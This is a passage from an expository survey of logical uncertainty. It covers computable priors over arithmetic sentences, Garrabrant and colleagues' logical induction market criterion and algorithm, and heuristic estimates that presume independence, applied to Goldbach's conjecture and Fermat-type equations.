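Lopez-Wild's own theorem states that no merely finitely additive probability measure is computable on a countably generated algebra of sets, meaning one built up from a countable list of sets. A merely finitely additive measure adds correctly over finitely many exclusive cases, but not always over infinitely many. Bruno de Finetti wanted to allow such measures, including a fair lottery over all the natural numbers, in which each number has probability 0 but the probability that some number wins is 1. The lottery is not countably additive because infinitely many zeros do not add up to 1. In the theorem, a measure is computable if a machine that receives an infinite code for a set can print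 closer and closer approximations to the set's probability. The code lists the basic open sets that contain the set in the algebra's order topology, a notion of nearness based on which sets include which.

The lottery illustrates the argument. Suppose a machine reads a set's description one entry at a time, "contains 1, contains 2, contains 3" and so on, and must give the set's probability to within a quarter. It has to answer after finitely many entries, say $m$. The set could still be all the natural numbers, which has probability 1, or just the first $m$, which has probability 0, and no answer is within a quarter of both.

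This argument depends on a code that reveals the members of a set a few at a time. A machine that received finite descriptions, such as "every number except 3 and 8", could easily compute the lottery's probability for any set that is finite or leaves out only finitely many numbers. It would print 0 for the finite sets and 1 for the others. Sentences of arithmetic are also finite descriptions, so the argument doesn't carry over to them directly. It would add little if it did, because Mercier and colleagues show that every function that is coherent over PA already corresponds to a countably additive measure on the complete extensions of PA. This countable additivity doesn't make the function computable.

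### Learning general laws from their instances

Marcus Hutter and three co-authors wanted probabilities that let an agent learn general laws. Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, keep the Gaifman condition and add a form of regularity, the requirement not to give 0 to things that might be true. Together these allow the function to confirm a law from its instances. Let $B(n)$ say that raven number $n$ is black, and suppose that the law "all ravens are black" has an initial probability $p$ above 0. By the Gaifman condition, the probability that the first $n$ ravens are all black falls towards $p$ as $n$ grows. So

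$$\Pr(\forall x\,B(x) \mid B(1) \wedge \dots \wedge B(n)) = \frac{p}{\Pr(B(1) \wedge \dots \wedge B(n))} \to 1$$

The strongest version of the new requirement would give a positive probability to every consistent sentence, but this contradicts the Gaifman condition. For example, PA can't prove its own consistency, so the sentence "PA contains a proof of a contradiction" is consistent with PA. But PA refutes every instance of the sentence, because one can check that any particular proof doesn't end in a contradiction. The Gaifman condition therefore gives the sentence probability 0. Hutter and colleagues construct functions that satisfy both the condition and a weaker version of the requirement.

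Their approach is not computable. If the function gives the axioms of PA probability 1, it must also give probability 1 to every arithmetical truth, so it is not even limit computable. In 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that there is also a serious drawback to using a computable process that keeps only part of what they wanted, so that an agent who checks more and more even numbers would at least become confident of Goldbach's conjecture if it is true. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which hosted the workshop, announced the result in *New report* (2014).

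Their result concerns two kinds of sentence. Goldbach's conjecture is that every number passes a test that a program can complete. The twin prime conjecture is that for every number there is another such that the pair passes a test of this kind. Suppose the agent's credence in every true sentence of Goldbach's form tends to 1, and her credences have some plausible coherence properties. Then for any positive threshold, there is a true sentence of the twin prime conjecture's form in which her credence ends up below that threshold.

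The argument assumes that her credences converge to a coherent limit. If the twin prime conjecture is false, there are no twin primes above some number $n$. The claim that there are none above that $n$ is then a true sentence like Goldbach's, so her credence in it tends to 1. Since this claim contradicts the twin prime conjecture, her credence in the conjecture tends to 0. The same holds for every false sentence of the same form as the twin prime conjecture. If her credence in every true sentence of this form stayed above, say, 1%, a program could separate the true ones from the false ones in the limit by watching her credences. But a standard result shows that no program can do this, even in the limit. So her credence in some true sentences of this form must end at or below 1%, and the same argument works for any smaller positive number.

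### Drawing a theory at random

Abram Demski gave up the Gaifman condition instead. In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), he looked for a prior, a set of probabilities to hold before learning anything. *Logical Prior Probability* points out that a general method for predicting strings of bits, applied to sentences coded as bits, would ignore what the sentences mean. After learning some sentences, it would still give some probability to their negations.

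Demski's prior, which Hahn describes in a note on later work at MIRI, comes from a random process that builds a theory one sentence at a time. The process draws sentences at random with probability proportional to $2^{-\text{length}}$, so short sentences are more likely. It adds each sentence to the theory unless the sentence contradicts the theory or already follows from it. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the theory ends up implying it. Each run produces a consistent theory, so the probabilities are coherent. If the process starts from the axioms of PA, "2 + 2 = 5" gets probability 0, and every sentence consistent with PA gets a positive probability because it might be drawn first.

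A sentence's length is a poor guide to its truth. Suppose that PA can't decide Goldbach's conjecture, and that the conjecture's negation is one symbol longer. The process is then twice as likely to draw the conjecture as its negation on each draw. If these were the only two sentences that could settle the matter, the conjecture would have a probability of 2/3 only because its negation has an extra symbol. Checking more even numbers would not change this probability, since PA already settles each of those cases.

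The prior is coherent over PA, so it can't be computable. The process has to determine whether each new sentence contradicts the theory so far, which no program can always do. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* notes that the prior is still limit computable, since using more and more computing power to search for contradictions approximates it better and better. The post contrasts this with a prior due to Sam Eisenstat, which a program can approximate because the random process almost certainly settles a given sentence by a particular time. A prior that a program can compute to any precision can't give probability 1 to every theorem of PA from the start, by the theorem of Mercier and colleagues.

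Demski and others have since proposed several variations. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty A Modification to the Demski Prior* describes one that draws programs that print lists of sentences, instead of drawing single sentences. It seemed likely to be good at learning from observations, but *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that it is not, using a proof sketch with an acknowledged hole. Another variation, in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, protects an agent against anyone who tries to manipulate her credences by choosing which theorems to prove to her. While a sentence is unsettled, its probability can't fall below the chance that the process draws it next, and the same limit applies to its negation. Nobody can therefore push its probability arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 without settling it. Her credences converge whatever the order of the proofs.

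### Giving up coherence or giving up sentences

In a later paper (2004) on reasoning with limited resources, Gaifman assigned probabilities to small, local sets of arithmetical sentences rather than to all of them at once. The probabilities must be coherent within each set, given the logical relations the agent has worked out. If a set contains ten claims, one for each possible value of the $10^{100}$th digit of pi, the agent can give each a probability of 0.1. If it contains "2 + 2 = 5" and the steps of its refutation, the agent must give the equation a probability of 0. On this approach, no single probability function covers all of arithmetic. A sentence may have different probabilities in different sets, and the agent needs some other way of choosing which sentences to consider together.

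A less drastic restriction is to include only sentences that a finite search can settle, such as those about sums and digits. A program can then compute each sentence's coherent probability by finding out whether the sentence is true. Another option is to drop multiplication. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that a program can decide every sentence about addition alone, but this language can't express Goldbach's conjecture or define pi. *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) restricts the subject matter instead, using computable probabilities to model agents who learn from a stream of observations.

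The table compares these options on the three sentences. Its entries for Goldbach's conjecture apply if the conjecture is true but unprovable in PA.

| Kind of probability | "2 + 2 = 5" | A wrong value of the digit of pi | Goldbach's conjecture | Can a program compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent over PA, with the Gaifman condition | 0 | 0 | 1 | No, not even in the limit |
| Coherent over PA, without the condition | 0 | 0 | Anything from 0 to 1 | In the limit at best |
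| Coherent, but only for sentences that a finite search can settle | 0 | 0 | None | Yes, given enough time |
| Coherent within a small set of sentences | 0, if the set contains the refutation | Can be 0.1 | Depends on the set | Yes, for a suitable set |

Only the last of these allows a sensible bet on the digit. To keep the whole language and still have a program assign the probabilities, one has to let the program's credences be incoherent at every finite time and require only that they become coherent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues took this approach when they constructed logical inductors. No program can calculate how close such credences are to their limit, because one could then use it to compute the limit itself, which is uncomputable. The credences a bettor would actually use must therefore be good by some standard other than their distance from the limit.

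## Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues propose that a bounded agent's credences are good enough if nobody with limited computing time can use them to make unlimited profits at limited risk. They call a process that meets this standard a logical inductor.

The standard set by Garrabrant and colleagues weakens the Dutch-book argument by limiting how fast the bookmaker can compute, whereas Hacking limited what the bookmaker knows. The bookmaker may notice things that the agent has missed, but only if a polynomial-time program could notice them.

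### A market in sentences

Every sentence of arithmetic has a price between 0 and 1 on each day, and the price is the agent's credence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The agent has to buy or sell shares at the listed prices. (A "day" is just a stage of the computation.)

A deductive process releases a finite list of theorems each day. In the standard example, the list for day $n$ contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most $n$ characters. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, compares the deductive process to a theorem prover for some trusted set of axioms. The agent sees these theorems, but it also has to price all the sentences that the process has not reached.

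The agent's beliefs on a given day are only the prices on that day's list. Garrabrant and colleagues explain this choice with the sentence "1 + 1 is even". Most people know this is true, but if the sentence has fourteen or fifteen 1s, they have to stop and count. An agent therefore does not yet believe what it could find out by counting.

A trader is a program that places an order each day. On day $n$ it has time polynomial in $n$ to work out a strategy, and the number of shares it buys or sells may depend on all prices through that day. In one of the paper's examples, "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture costs 98 cents. A trader buys four shares in "1 + 1 = 2", sells three in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and sells one in Goldbach's conjecture, for a net payment of $2.47. Once the deductive process releases "1 + 1 = 2", the four shares are worth $4 and the trader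 owes nothing on the three it sold. It is then ahead by $1.53 if Goldbach's conjecture is false and by 53 cents if it is true.

### What counts as exploitation

Judging a trader's success requires valuing shares in sentences that the deductive process may never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues value them using worlds, which they define as assignments of "true" or "false" to all sentences. A world is plausible on day $n$ if it treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly and makes every sentence released so far true. An equation such as "2 + 2 = 5" counts as an unanalysed sentence, so it is true in some plausible worlds until the deductive process releases enough to exclude them.

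Let $T_i(\varphi)$ be the number of shares in $\varphi$ that the trader buys on day $i$ (negative if it sells), $P_i(\varphi)$ the price, and $W(\varphi)$ either 1 or 0 according to whether $\varphi$ is true in the world $W$. The trader's total gain by day $n$, as valued in $W$, is

$$G_n(W) = \sum_{i \leq n} \sum_{\varphi} T_i(\varphi)\,\bigl(W(\varphi) - P_i(\varphi)\bigr)$$

The trader exploits the market if the values of $G_n(W)$, taken over every day $n$ and every world $W$ that is plausible on that day, are bounded below but not above. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

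Suppose the price of "2 + 2 = 5" stays at 20 cents forever, and the deductive process refutes the equation on day 100. A trader sells one share every day. By day 99 it has sold 99 shares, and in a plausible world where 2 + 2 = 5 it has lost 80 cents on each, or $79.20 in all. From day 100 the equation is false in every plausible world, so the trader has gained 20 cents on every share sold, and its gains grow without limit. It exploits the market because it never risked more than $79.20.

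The lower bound excludes reckless strategies, such as doubling the stake after each loss. A gambler who does this will come out ahead if he eventually wins, but there is no limit to what he may lose first.

A trader can also exploit a market without ever holding a share that pays out. Suppose that PA proves "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" but proves neither $\varphi$ nor $\psi$, and that a trader spends $5 on ten shares in $\varphi$ at 20 cents each and ten in $\psi$ at 30 cents each. Once "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" has been proved, at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10, even though PA never settles which sentence is true. If the trader can keep buying at those prices, its gains have no upper bound. The criterion therefore constrains credences in undecidable sentences too.

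### An algorithm that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable market satisfying the criterion exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm has three parts, called MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

MarketMaker sets prices against a single trader whose strategy it knows. Take any list of prices $p$ and adjust it as follows. Raise the price of each sentence by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or lower it by the number the trader would sell, but don't let it go above 1 or below 0:

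$$p'(\varphi) = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ p(\varphi) + T(p)(\varphi))\bigr)$$

By a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer, some list of prices stays the same under this adjustment, provided that the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices. If the trader still wants to buy a sentence at those prices, its price must be $1, because otherwise the adjustment would raise it. A share bought for $1 can't bring a profit. If the trader wants to sell, the price must be $0, and selling at that price can't bring a profit either. So the trader can't profit in any world.

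For example, a trader who buys $0.3 - p$ shares at price $p$ (and so sells if the price is above 30 cents) will face a price of exactly 30 cents and do nothing. A trader who buys one share whatever the price will face a price of $1.

These exact prices may be irrational numbers, so MarketMaker searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$ in any world. Over all days, the trader gains less than $1.

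Traders' orders must change continuously with prices because some sentences are about the market itself. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader who bought it at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other price would profit whatever the price was. If the trader's orders must change continuously, there is a price between buying and selling at which it does not trade, and MarketMaker can set that price.

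MarketMaker can only deal with one trader, but there are infinitely many polynomial-time traders. They can be pooled into one, but the bad traders might then lose more than the good ones gain. Budgeter prevents this by scaling down a trader's orders so that its total losses can't exceed a budget of $b$ dollars in any plausible world. If the trader would never have lost that much anyway, Budgeter leaves its orders alone. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses by definition, so a large enough budget doesn't affect it.

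TradingFirm does the pooling. No program can tell in general which programs run in polynomial time, so TradingFirm goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, and places no order for a program that runs out of time. The $k$th trader joins on day $k$. TradingFirm includes a copy of it for every whole-dollar budget $b$, and multiplies the orders of each copy by $2^{-k-b}$. The most that the firm can lose is then

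$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \sum_{b=1}^{\infty} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2$$

dollars. If any one trader can make unlimited gains at limited risk, so can the firm, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited.

The complete algorithm runs TradingFirm each day to get the pooled strategy, then uses MarketMaker to set prices against it. If some polynomial-time trader exploited these prices, TradingFirm would exploit them too. But MarketMaker keeps TradingFirm's gains below $1, so no such trader exists.

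The resulting prices are a compromise between the traders. Suppose only two traders trade on a sentence, and their weighted orders at price $p$ are $2(0.1 - p)$ and $0.7 - p$. These orders cancel out at 30 cents, the average of 10 and 70 cents with twice the weight on 10. A trader that keeps losing soon has little of its budget left to influence prices.

### Why the price of a digit approaches ten cents

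The precise example that Garrabrant and colleagues use is the digit of pi in position $\text{Ack}(n,n)$, where Ack is the Ackermann function, though they often describe their result in terms of "the $n$th digit of pi is a 7". The simpler version is inexact because computing the $n$th digit takes only polynomial time in $n$. A trader could compute the digit on day $n$ and bet on the right answer, so the price would have to approach 0 or 1. The Ackermann function grows so fast that $\text{Ack}(3,3)$ is 61 while $\text{Ack}(4,4)$ has more digits than the observable universe has atoms. The sentence about that digit is still easy to write down, but nobody knows a quick way to find the digit.

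Suppose on each day $n$ the market charges 15 cents for a share in the $n$th of these sentences. If one digit in ten is a 7, a trader who sells a share in each would receive $15 and pay out about $10 for every hundred shares.

This strategy doesn't exploit the market, however. The digits take longer and longer to compute, so the trader would have more and more outstanding shares that the deductive process had not yet settled. In one plausible world all of these digits are 7s and the trader has lost 85 cents on each share, so its possible losses have no limit.

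The trader that Garrabrant and colleagues construct avoids this by never having more than one share outstanding. It sells a share, waits until the deductive process has settled the digit, and only then sells another. After $m$ settled sales it has gained about

$$0.15m - 0.10m = 0.05m$$

dollars. An unlucky start can cost it only a finite amount, and the one outstanding share can cost it at most 85 cents more. Its losses are limited and its gains are not, so it exploits the market.

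A legitimate trader's orders must vary continuously with the price, so this one might sell nothing at 12.5 cents or less, a whole share at 15 cents or more, and a fraction of a share in between. It must also run in polynomial time, but checking whether the deductive process has settled a digit may take much longer. So it does only a limited number of checking steps each day, and treats the share as outstanding until a check succeeds. The delay doesn't matter, because late profits count as much as early ones in the definition of exploitation.

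A similar trader would buy shares if the price kept returning to 5 cents. In general, the price can differ from 10 cents by more than any given margin on only finitely many days, so

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} P_n(\text{“the } \text{Ack}(n,n)\text{th digit of pi is a 7”}) = 0.1$$

The result depends on the unproved assumption that no polynomial-time method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out an infinite selection of these digits of pi in which the proportion of 7s tends to anything other than one in ten. Digits that meet this condition are pseudorandom to the traders, although each one is determinate. The price of each sentence still goes to 0 or 1 after the deductive process has had time to settle it.

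The sentence about the $10^{100}$th digit is the hundredth in another sequence, "the $10^n$th digit of pi is a 7". If these digits are also pseudorandom in this sense, the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ approaches 10 cents as $n$ grows. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the price of the hundredth sentence is near 10 cents by day 100.

### How long "2 + 2 = 5" can keep a high price

The price of "2 + 2 = 5" must approach 0. If it stayed above some positive amount, a trader could sell a share every day after the refutation was published, as in the 20-cent example. But the criterion doesn't limit how long the price takes to fall.

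Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices in any way on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, because it can lose only a finite amount of money on those days. A logical inductor could therefore price "2 + 2 = 5" at $1 for the first $10^{100}$ days.

They also prove that no program can calculate a general deadline. Suppose that a program took any sentence and any margin, and named a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence was a theorem. One could then decide whether a sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once:

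- Look for a proof of the sentence.
- Look for a day after one of its deadlines on which its price is still too low.

If the sentence is a theorem, the search for a proof will succeed. If it isn't, its probability approaches a limit below 1, so for some small margin, the probability will not be within that margin of 1 at the deadline. This procedure would therefore decide which sentences are theorems of PA, which no program can do.

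The logical induction algorithm gives a price of 0 to every sentence that the pooled traders are not yet trading. In its earliest days, "2 + 2 = 5" may well have a price of 0, but "2 + 2 ≠ 5" may too, so the low price would not show that the algorithm knew any arithmetic.

The guarantee is stronger for patterns than for single sentences. PA refutes every sentence in the sequence "$n + n = 2n + 1$", of which "2 + 2 = 5" is the second, and a program can write these sentences down quickly. It follows that the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ approaches 0, so a logical inductor must eventually reject such sums as soon as they come up. It can still fail on any finite number of them at the start. The criterion therefore does not require it to reject "2 + 2 = 5" on any particular day, although the demand for logical competence was that an agent should reject it now.

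### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties, nearly all by showing that a market without the property would give some trader an opportunity.

**Coherence in the limit.** The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below $p - \varepsilon$ and rising above $p + \varepsilon$, a trader could buy low and sell high, making at least $2\varepsilon$ each time. The limiting prices are coherent over PA, so no program can compute them, and the daily prices can only approach them.

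A logical inductor can learn a pattern in a sequence of theorems before it has proofs of them. If a program can write out the sequence in polynomial time, the probability the inductor assigns to the $n$th theorem on day $n$ approaches 1, however long the proof is. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though PA can't prove this in general. PA can still prove it for each input, because a proof can trace the program's run on that input. For large enough $n$, the inductor will be nearly certain by day $n$ that the output on input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2, which may be long before anyone could finish the run. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

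The same kind of learning applies to relations between sentences. Exactly one of the ten possible values of the $\text{Ack}(n,n)$th digit is correct, so the sum of the ten prices on day $n$ approaches 1. If the prices kept adding up to 2, like the credences of the man who paid $2 for ten tickets, a trader could sell a share in each value and gain $1 without knowing anything about pi.

**Calibration.** Suppose a program can write out a sequence of decidable sentences in polynomial time, and infinitely many of them are priced at about 80 cents on their day. If the proportion of true sentences among those converges, it converges to about 80%. If it doesn't converge, it still returns to about 80% infinitely often.

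In the second case, an agent's record can look terrible most of the time even though the agent has made no avoidable mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each block are all true if a particular remote digit of pi is even, and all false if it is odd. The right price for every sentence is 50 cents. But each new block makes up about nine-tenths of the sentences so far. After a true block, at least about 90% of the sentences priced at 50 cents have therefore been true, and after a false block, at most about 10% have been.

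**No extreme credences without proof.** If PA does not refute a sentence, its limiting price is above 0. To see why, imagine a trader with $1 to spend. It spends 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when the price falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price went to 0, the trader would end up with unlimited shares for a total of $1, and there would always be a plausible world in which they all paid out. Similarly, if PA doesn't prove a sentence, its limiting price is below 1. More exactly, there is a positive constant $C$ such that for any sentence $\varphi$ that PA does not refute

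$$P_\infty(\varphi) \geq C\, 2^{-\kappa(\varphi)}$$

where $\kappa(\varphi)$ is roughly the length of the shortest program that outputs $\varphi$. Simple sentences therefore keep more of their probability than complicated ones. This is a restriction on the limit only, since prices may be 0 or 1 for no good reason on any finite number of days.

If PA can't decide Goldbach's conjecture, the probability a logical inductor assigns to it will never settle on 0 or 1, however many even numbers anyone checks. But if the conjecture is true, PA proves, for each $n$, the weaker claim that every even number from 4 up to $\text{Ack}(n,n)$ is the sum of two primes, and the probability the inductor assigns to this claim on day $n$ approaches 1. The agent becomes nearly certain that nobody will find a counterexample within any range it can easily describe, while remaining uncertain of the conjecture itself.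 Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result about the consistency of PA. This combination of beliefs seems reasonable for a mathematician, although it falls short of the certainty in true general laws that Gaifman and Hutter wanted.

**Trust in future beliefs.** A logical inductor can have credences about its own later credences, because PA can describe the program that computes them. As $n$ grows, its credence on day $n$ in the $n$th sentence approaches the credence it expects to have in that sentence on some chosen later day. So it can't keep assigning 30% to conjectures while expecting to assign them 60% tomorrow. Roughly, its present credence in a sentence, conditional on the supposition that it will later be more than 95% confident of that sentence, is at least about 95%.

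It makes an exception for paradoxical sentences. One such sentence is true if and only if its price on day $n$ is below 80 cents. The price approaches 80 cents and stays so close that no trader can profit by predicting whether it will be slightly above or below. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how confident you are that you will be less than 80% confident of this very claim at ten tomorrow morning. If you become sure that you will be less than 80% confident, you have reason to think that you won't be, and vice versa.

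### Conceded limits and the defence

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes an enormous amount of computation, since MarketMaker finds prices by trying one list of fractions after another. It has no way to select the questions worth working on, so it doesn't resolve Savage's complaint that a calculation can cost more than the prize is worth. Its good properties hold only in the limit or after some unknown number of days.

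*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives neither upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do nor useful estimates of the computation it will need for a task. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open the tradeoff between an inductor's running time and how fast its prices converge.

The most serious difficulty is that no finite record of credences can violate the criterion. If someone has priced "2 + 2 = 5" at 20 cents for a thousand days, some continuation of her record would still make her a logical inductor. Mercier and colleagues' complaint about limit-computable probabilities therefore applies to a logical inductor's prices on any particular day.

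Garrabrant and colleagues defend the criterion partly by showing how much follows from it. They list seventeen properties that people have wanted in a good reasoner about mathematics. They designed their algorithm to have only two, computability and resistance to exploitation by efficient traders, and ten others followed. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is, much as the Dutch-book argument supports the laws of probability. The result is good evidence that the ten properties belong together, but it doesn't answer the complaint about time, because the proven guarantees all concern the limit or what happens after enough days.

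Garrabrant and colleagues also compare logical induction to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. Solomonoff's ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis about its observations and gives more weight to simple ones. No program can implement it, but its basic idea of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalizing complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning. They hope the basic idea behind logical induction will be useful in the same way.

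One part of logical induction, its use of traders, does seem promising for practical use. In most methods of this kind, each expert has to make its own predictions, but a trader only has to find something wrong with the combined prediction. If the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to 80 cents, a trader can buy both and make 20 cents without knowing what the sentence is about. A large model can therefore draw on many small pieces of logical knowledge, none of which would be enough to predict anything by itself.

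The choice of polynomial time is not essential either. Allowing only traders that run in about $n^2$ steps gives a less capable inductor that takes less time to run. The theory can therefore be adapted to different agents, but it doesn't specify which traders a particular bettor ought to be able to withstand.

### From credences to choices

Logical induction gives a bettor only credences, but she also has to decide how to act. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a related idea directly to decisions. Roughly, it requires an agent to test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and to follow the hypotheses that correctly predict high rewards.

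Suppose a casino with a much faster computer offers an agent a choice every day between 12 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if a remote digit of pi is a 7, with a new digit each time. One hypothesis is that she should take the ticket and will earn 15 cents on average. When she tests it, the tickets pay only about 10 cents on average. Another hypothesis is that she should take the cash and will earn 12 cents, which is what she gets. She ends up taking the cash on most days without computing any digits. She has to keep testing the ticket occasionally, but if she does so less and less often, the average daily cost of testing approaches zero.

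Oesterheld and colleagues have another reason to drop logical omniscience. It leads to contradictions when an agent's surroundings contain a description of the agent. An omniscient agent would know the output of its own program before it chose, and its program might be written to do the opposite of whatever it foresaw. This is a realistic possibility in game theory, where each player tries to predict the others. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem for their agents. Folk theorems show that players who meet repeatedly can settle into a wide range of outcomes, including cooperative ones.

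The theory is a step towards making logical uncertainty useful for decisions. But an agent can test something infinitely often without testing it in the first $10^{100}$ days, so the requirement to test, like the logical induction criterion, does not limit how long an agent may choose badly.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests using logical inductors in programs that read each other's code before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove in PA that its opponent will cooperate. By a surprising theorem of logic, two FairBots cooperate. In practice, a program can only search for proofs up to some length, and it still has to act if it finds none. A logical inductor could supply a credence that the opponent will cooperate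 while the program is still searching for a proof.

That would be a natural use for logical induction, but a program that meets an unfamiliar opponent only once needs a credence that is reliable when they meet. One of Levine's open problems is to find explicit figures for how long a proof FairBot must be able to search for before two copies will cooperate. For a logical inductor, the corresponding figure would be the day by which its price for a given sentence can be trusted. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem about deadlines shows that no program can supply this figure for every theorem.

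## Estimates that presume independence until shown otherwise

A logical inductor comes to rely on a kind of reasoning after that reasoning has succeeded many times, but mathematicians often form a confident opinion about an unproved statement from a single argument. Most believe Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, partly because of a rough calculation of how many ways each even number can be written as a sum of two primes.

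The calculation multiplies two probabilities that nobody has shown to be independent. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, state the rule behind it as follows. If you have estimates of the probabilities of $A$ and $B$ but know nothing about how $A$ and $B$ are related, use

$$\Pr(A \wedge B) \approx \Pr(A)\Pr(B)$$

and revise the result if you later notice a connection. They don't claim to have invented the rule, which the mathematician Terence Tao had set out in much the same form in 2012.

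### Goldbach's conjecture with numbers

Near a large number $n$, about one whole number in $\ln n$ is prime, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. Near a million this is about one in 13.8.

There are 500,000 ways to split 1,000,000 into two positive whole numbers, ignoring their order. Suppose that each number has a 1 in 13.8 chance of being prime, and that the two chances are independent. Both numbers are then prime with a probability of about 1 in 191, so we should expect about 2,620 of the splits to consist of two primes. For any even $n$, the same reasoning gives

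$$\frac{n}{2} \times \frac{1}{\ln n} \times \frac{1}{\ln n} = \frac{n}{2(\ln n)^2}$$

Each number is either prime or not, so the probabilities describe the uncertainty of someone who knows only how large the numbers are.

Tomás Oliveira e Silva and two colleagues have confirmed the conjecture by computer for every even number up to $4 \times 10^{18}$. The next even number has about $2 \times 10^{18}$ splits, and the formula predicts that about $10^{15}$ of them consist of two primes. It is a counterexample only if none do. If the splits are also independent of each other, the probability of this is

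$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{(\ln n)^2}\right)^{n/2} \approx e^{-n/(2(\ln n)^2)} \approx e^{-1.09 \times 10^{15}}$$

The probabilities shrink for larger even numbers, so their sum is only about 2,000 times the probability for the first unverified one. The expected number of counterexamples above the verified range is therefore a decimal that begins with more than 470 trillion zeros.

The computer search matters to this result. If we start from 4 instead, the formula predicts about fifteen counterexamples, nearly all below 500, but there are none. Either we were very lucky or the formula leaves something out.

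### What the first estimate leaves out

The number 1,000,000 is the sum of two primes in 5,402 ways, about twice as many as the formula predicts. The formula doesn't account for the two numbers in each split being either both odd or both even, since their sum is even. Only the odd splits, which make up half of the total, are useful. An odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a number chosen at random, so each odd split is four times as likely to consist of two primes as the formula assumes. Correcting for this doubles the estimate to about 5,240 and lowers the predicted number of counterexamples from about fifteen to about three.

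Divisibility by 3 has a similar effect. If $n$ is a multiple of 3 and one part of a split is not, then the other part isn't either. Multiples of 6 should therefore have about twice as many ways as other even numbers of the same size. For example, 96 has seven ways and 102 has eight, while 98 has three. Allowing for all the small primes, and for the fact that primes are more common among smaller numbers, gives an estimate of about 5,400 for 1,000,000.

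For large even numbers, these corrections raise the first estimate by at least 32%, which makes counterexamples even less likely. For odd numbers, the first formula fails because it ignores parity. It also gives about 2,620 ways to write 1,000,001 as a sum of two primes, but the true number is zero, because one of the primes would have to be 2, and 999,999 is divisible by 3. Most large odd numbers are not sums of two primes, but someone who overlooked parity could have used the formula to "show" that they all are, with an estimated chance of a counterexample that has hundreds of trillions of zeros after the decimal point.

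Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish two reasons for doubting such an estimate: the primes might happen to fall in an unlucky pattern, or someone may find a relation that changes the calculation. The 470 trillion zeros account only for the first possibility.

Fermat's Last Theorem, that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2, shows both the strength and the weakness of the method. For $n = 4$, a simple independence estimate gives a 2.8% chance of a solution. Checking the case $a = 6$ lowers this to 2.3%, and allowing for the fact that multiples of any solution are also solutions lowers it to 1.4%. The uneven spacing of fourth powers raises it to 1.7%, and their remainders on division by 5 raise it to 2.2%. None of these corrections changes the estimate much, and checking a modest number of further cases leaves about a 0.01% chance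 of a solution.

For cubes, the same method predicts infinitely many solutions, including about three with $a$ and $b$ up to a million, but there are none in that range. That would happen by chance about 5% of the time. But a formula turns any solution into a new and larger one, so the solutions are not independent. A more careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0.

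Such a reversal is unusual. In 1769, Leonhard Euler conjectured that $a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4$ has no solutions either. The method again predicts infinitely many solutions, thinly spread, and this time it was right. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution has $d = 422{,}481$.

### Turning the method into an algorithm

A proof verifier is a program that checks whether a purported proof of a statement is valid. Christiano and colleagues want a similar program for arguments that fall short of proof. Their heuristic estimator takes a quantity $X$ and a set of arguments $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$, and returns a best guess $\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$ of the value of $X$. For a statement, $X$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so the guess is a probability. The estimator doesn't look for arguments itself. It has to accept several at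 once because a later argument may undermine an earlier one.

They ask for six properties:

- **Constants.** The estimate of a plain number is that number.
- **Linearity.** The estimate of $aX + bY$ is $a$ times the estimate of $X$ plus $b$ times the estimate of $Y$.
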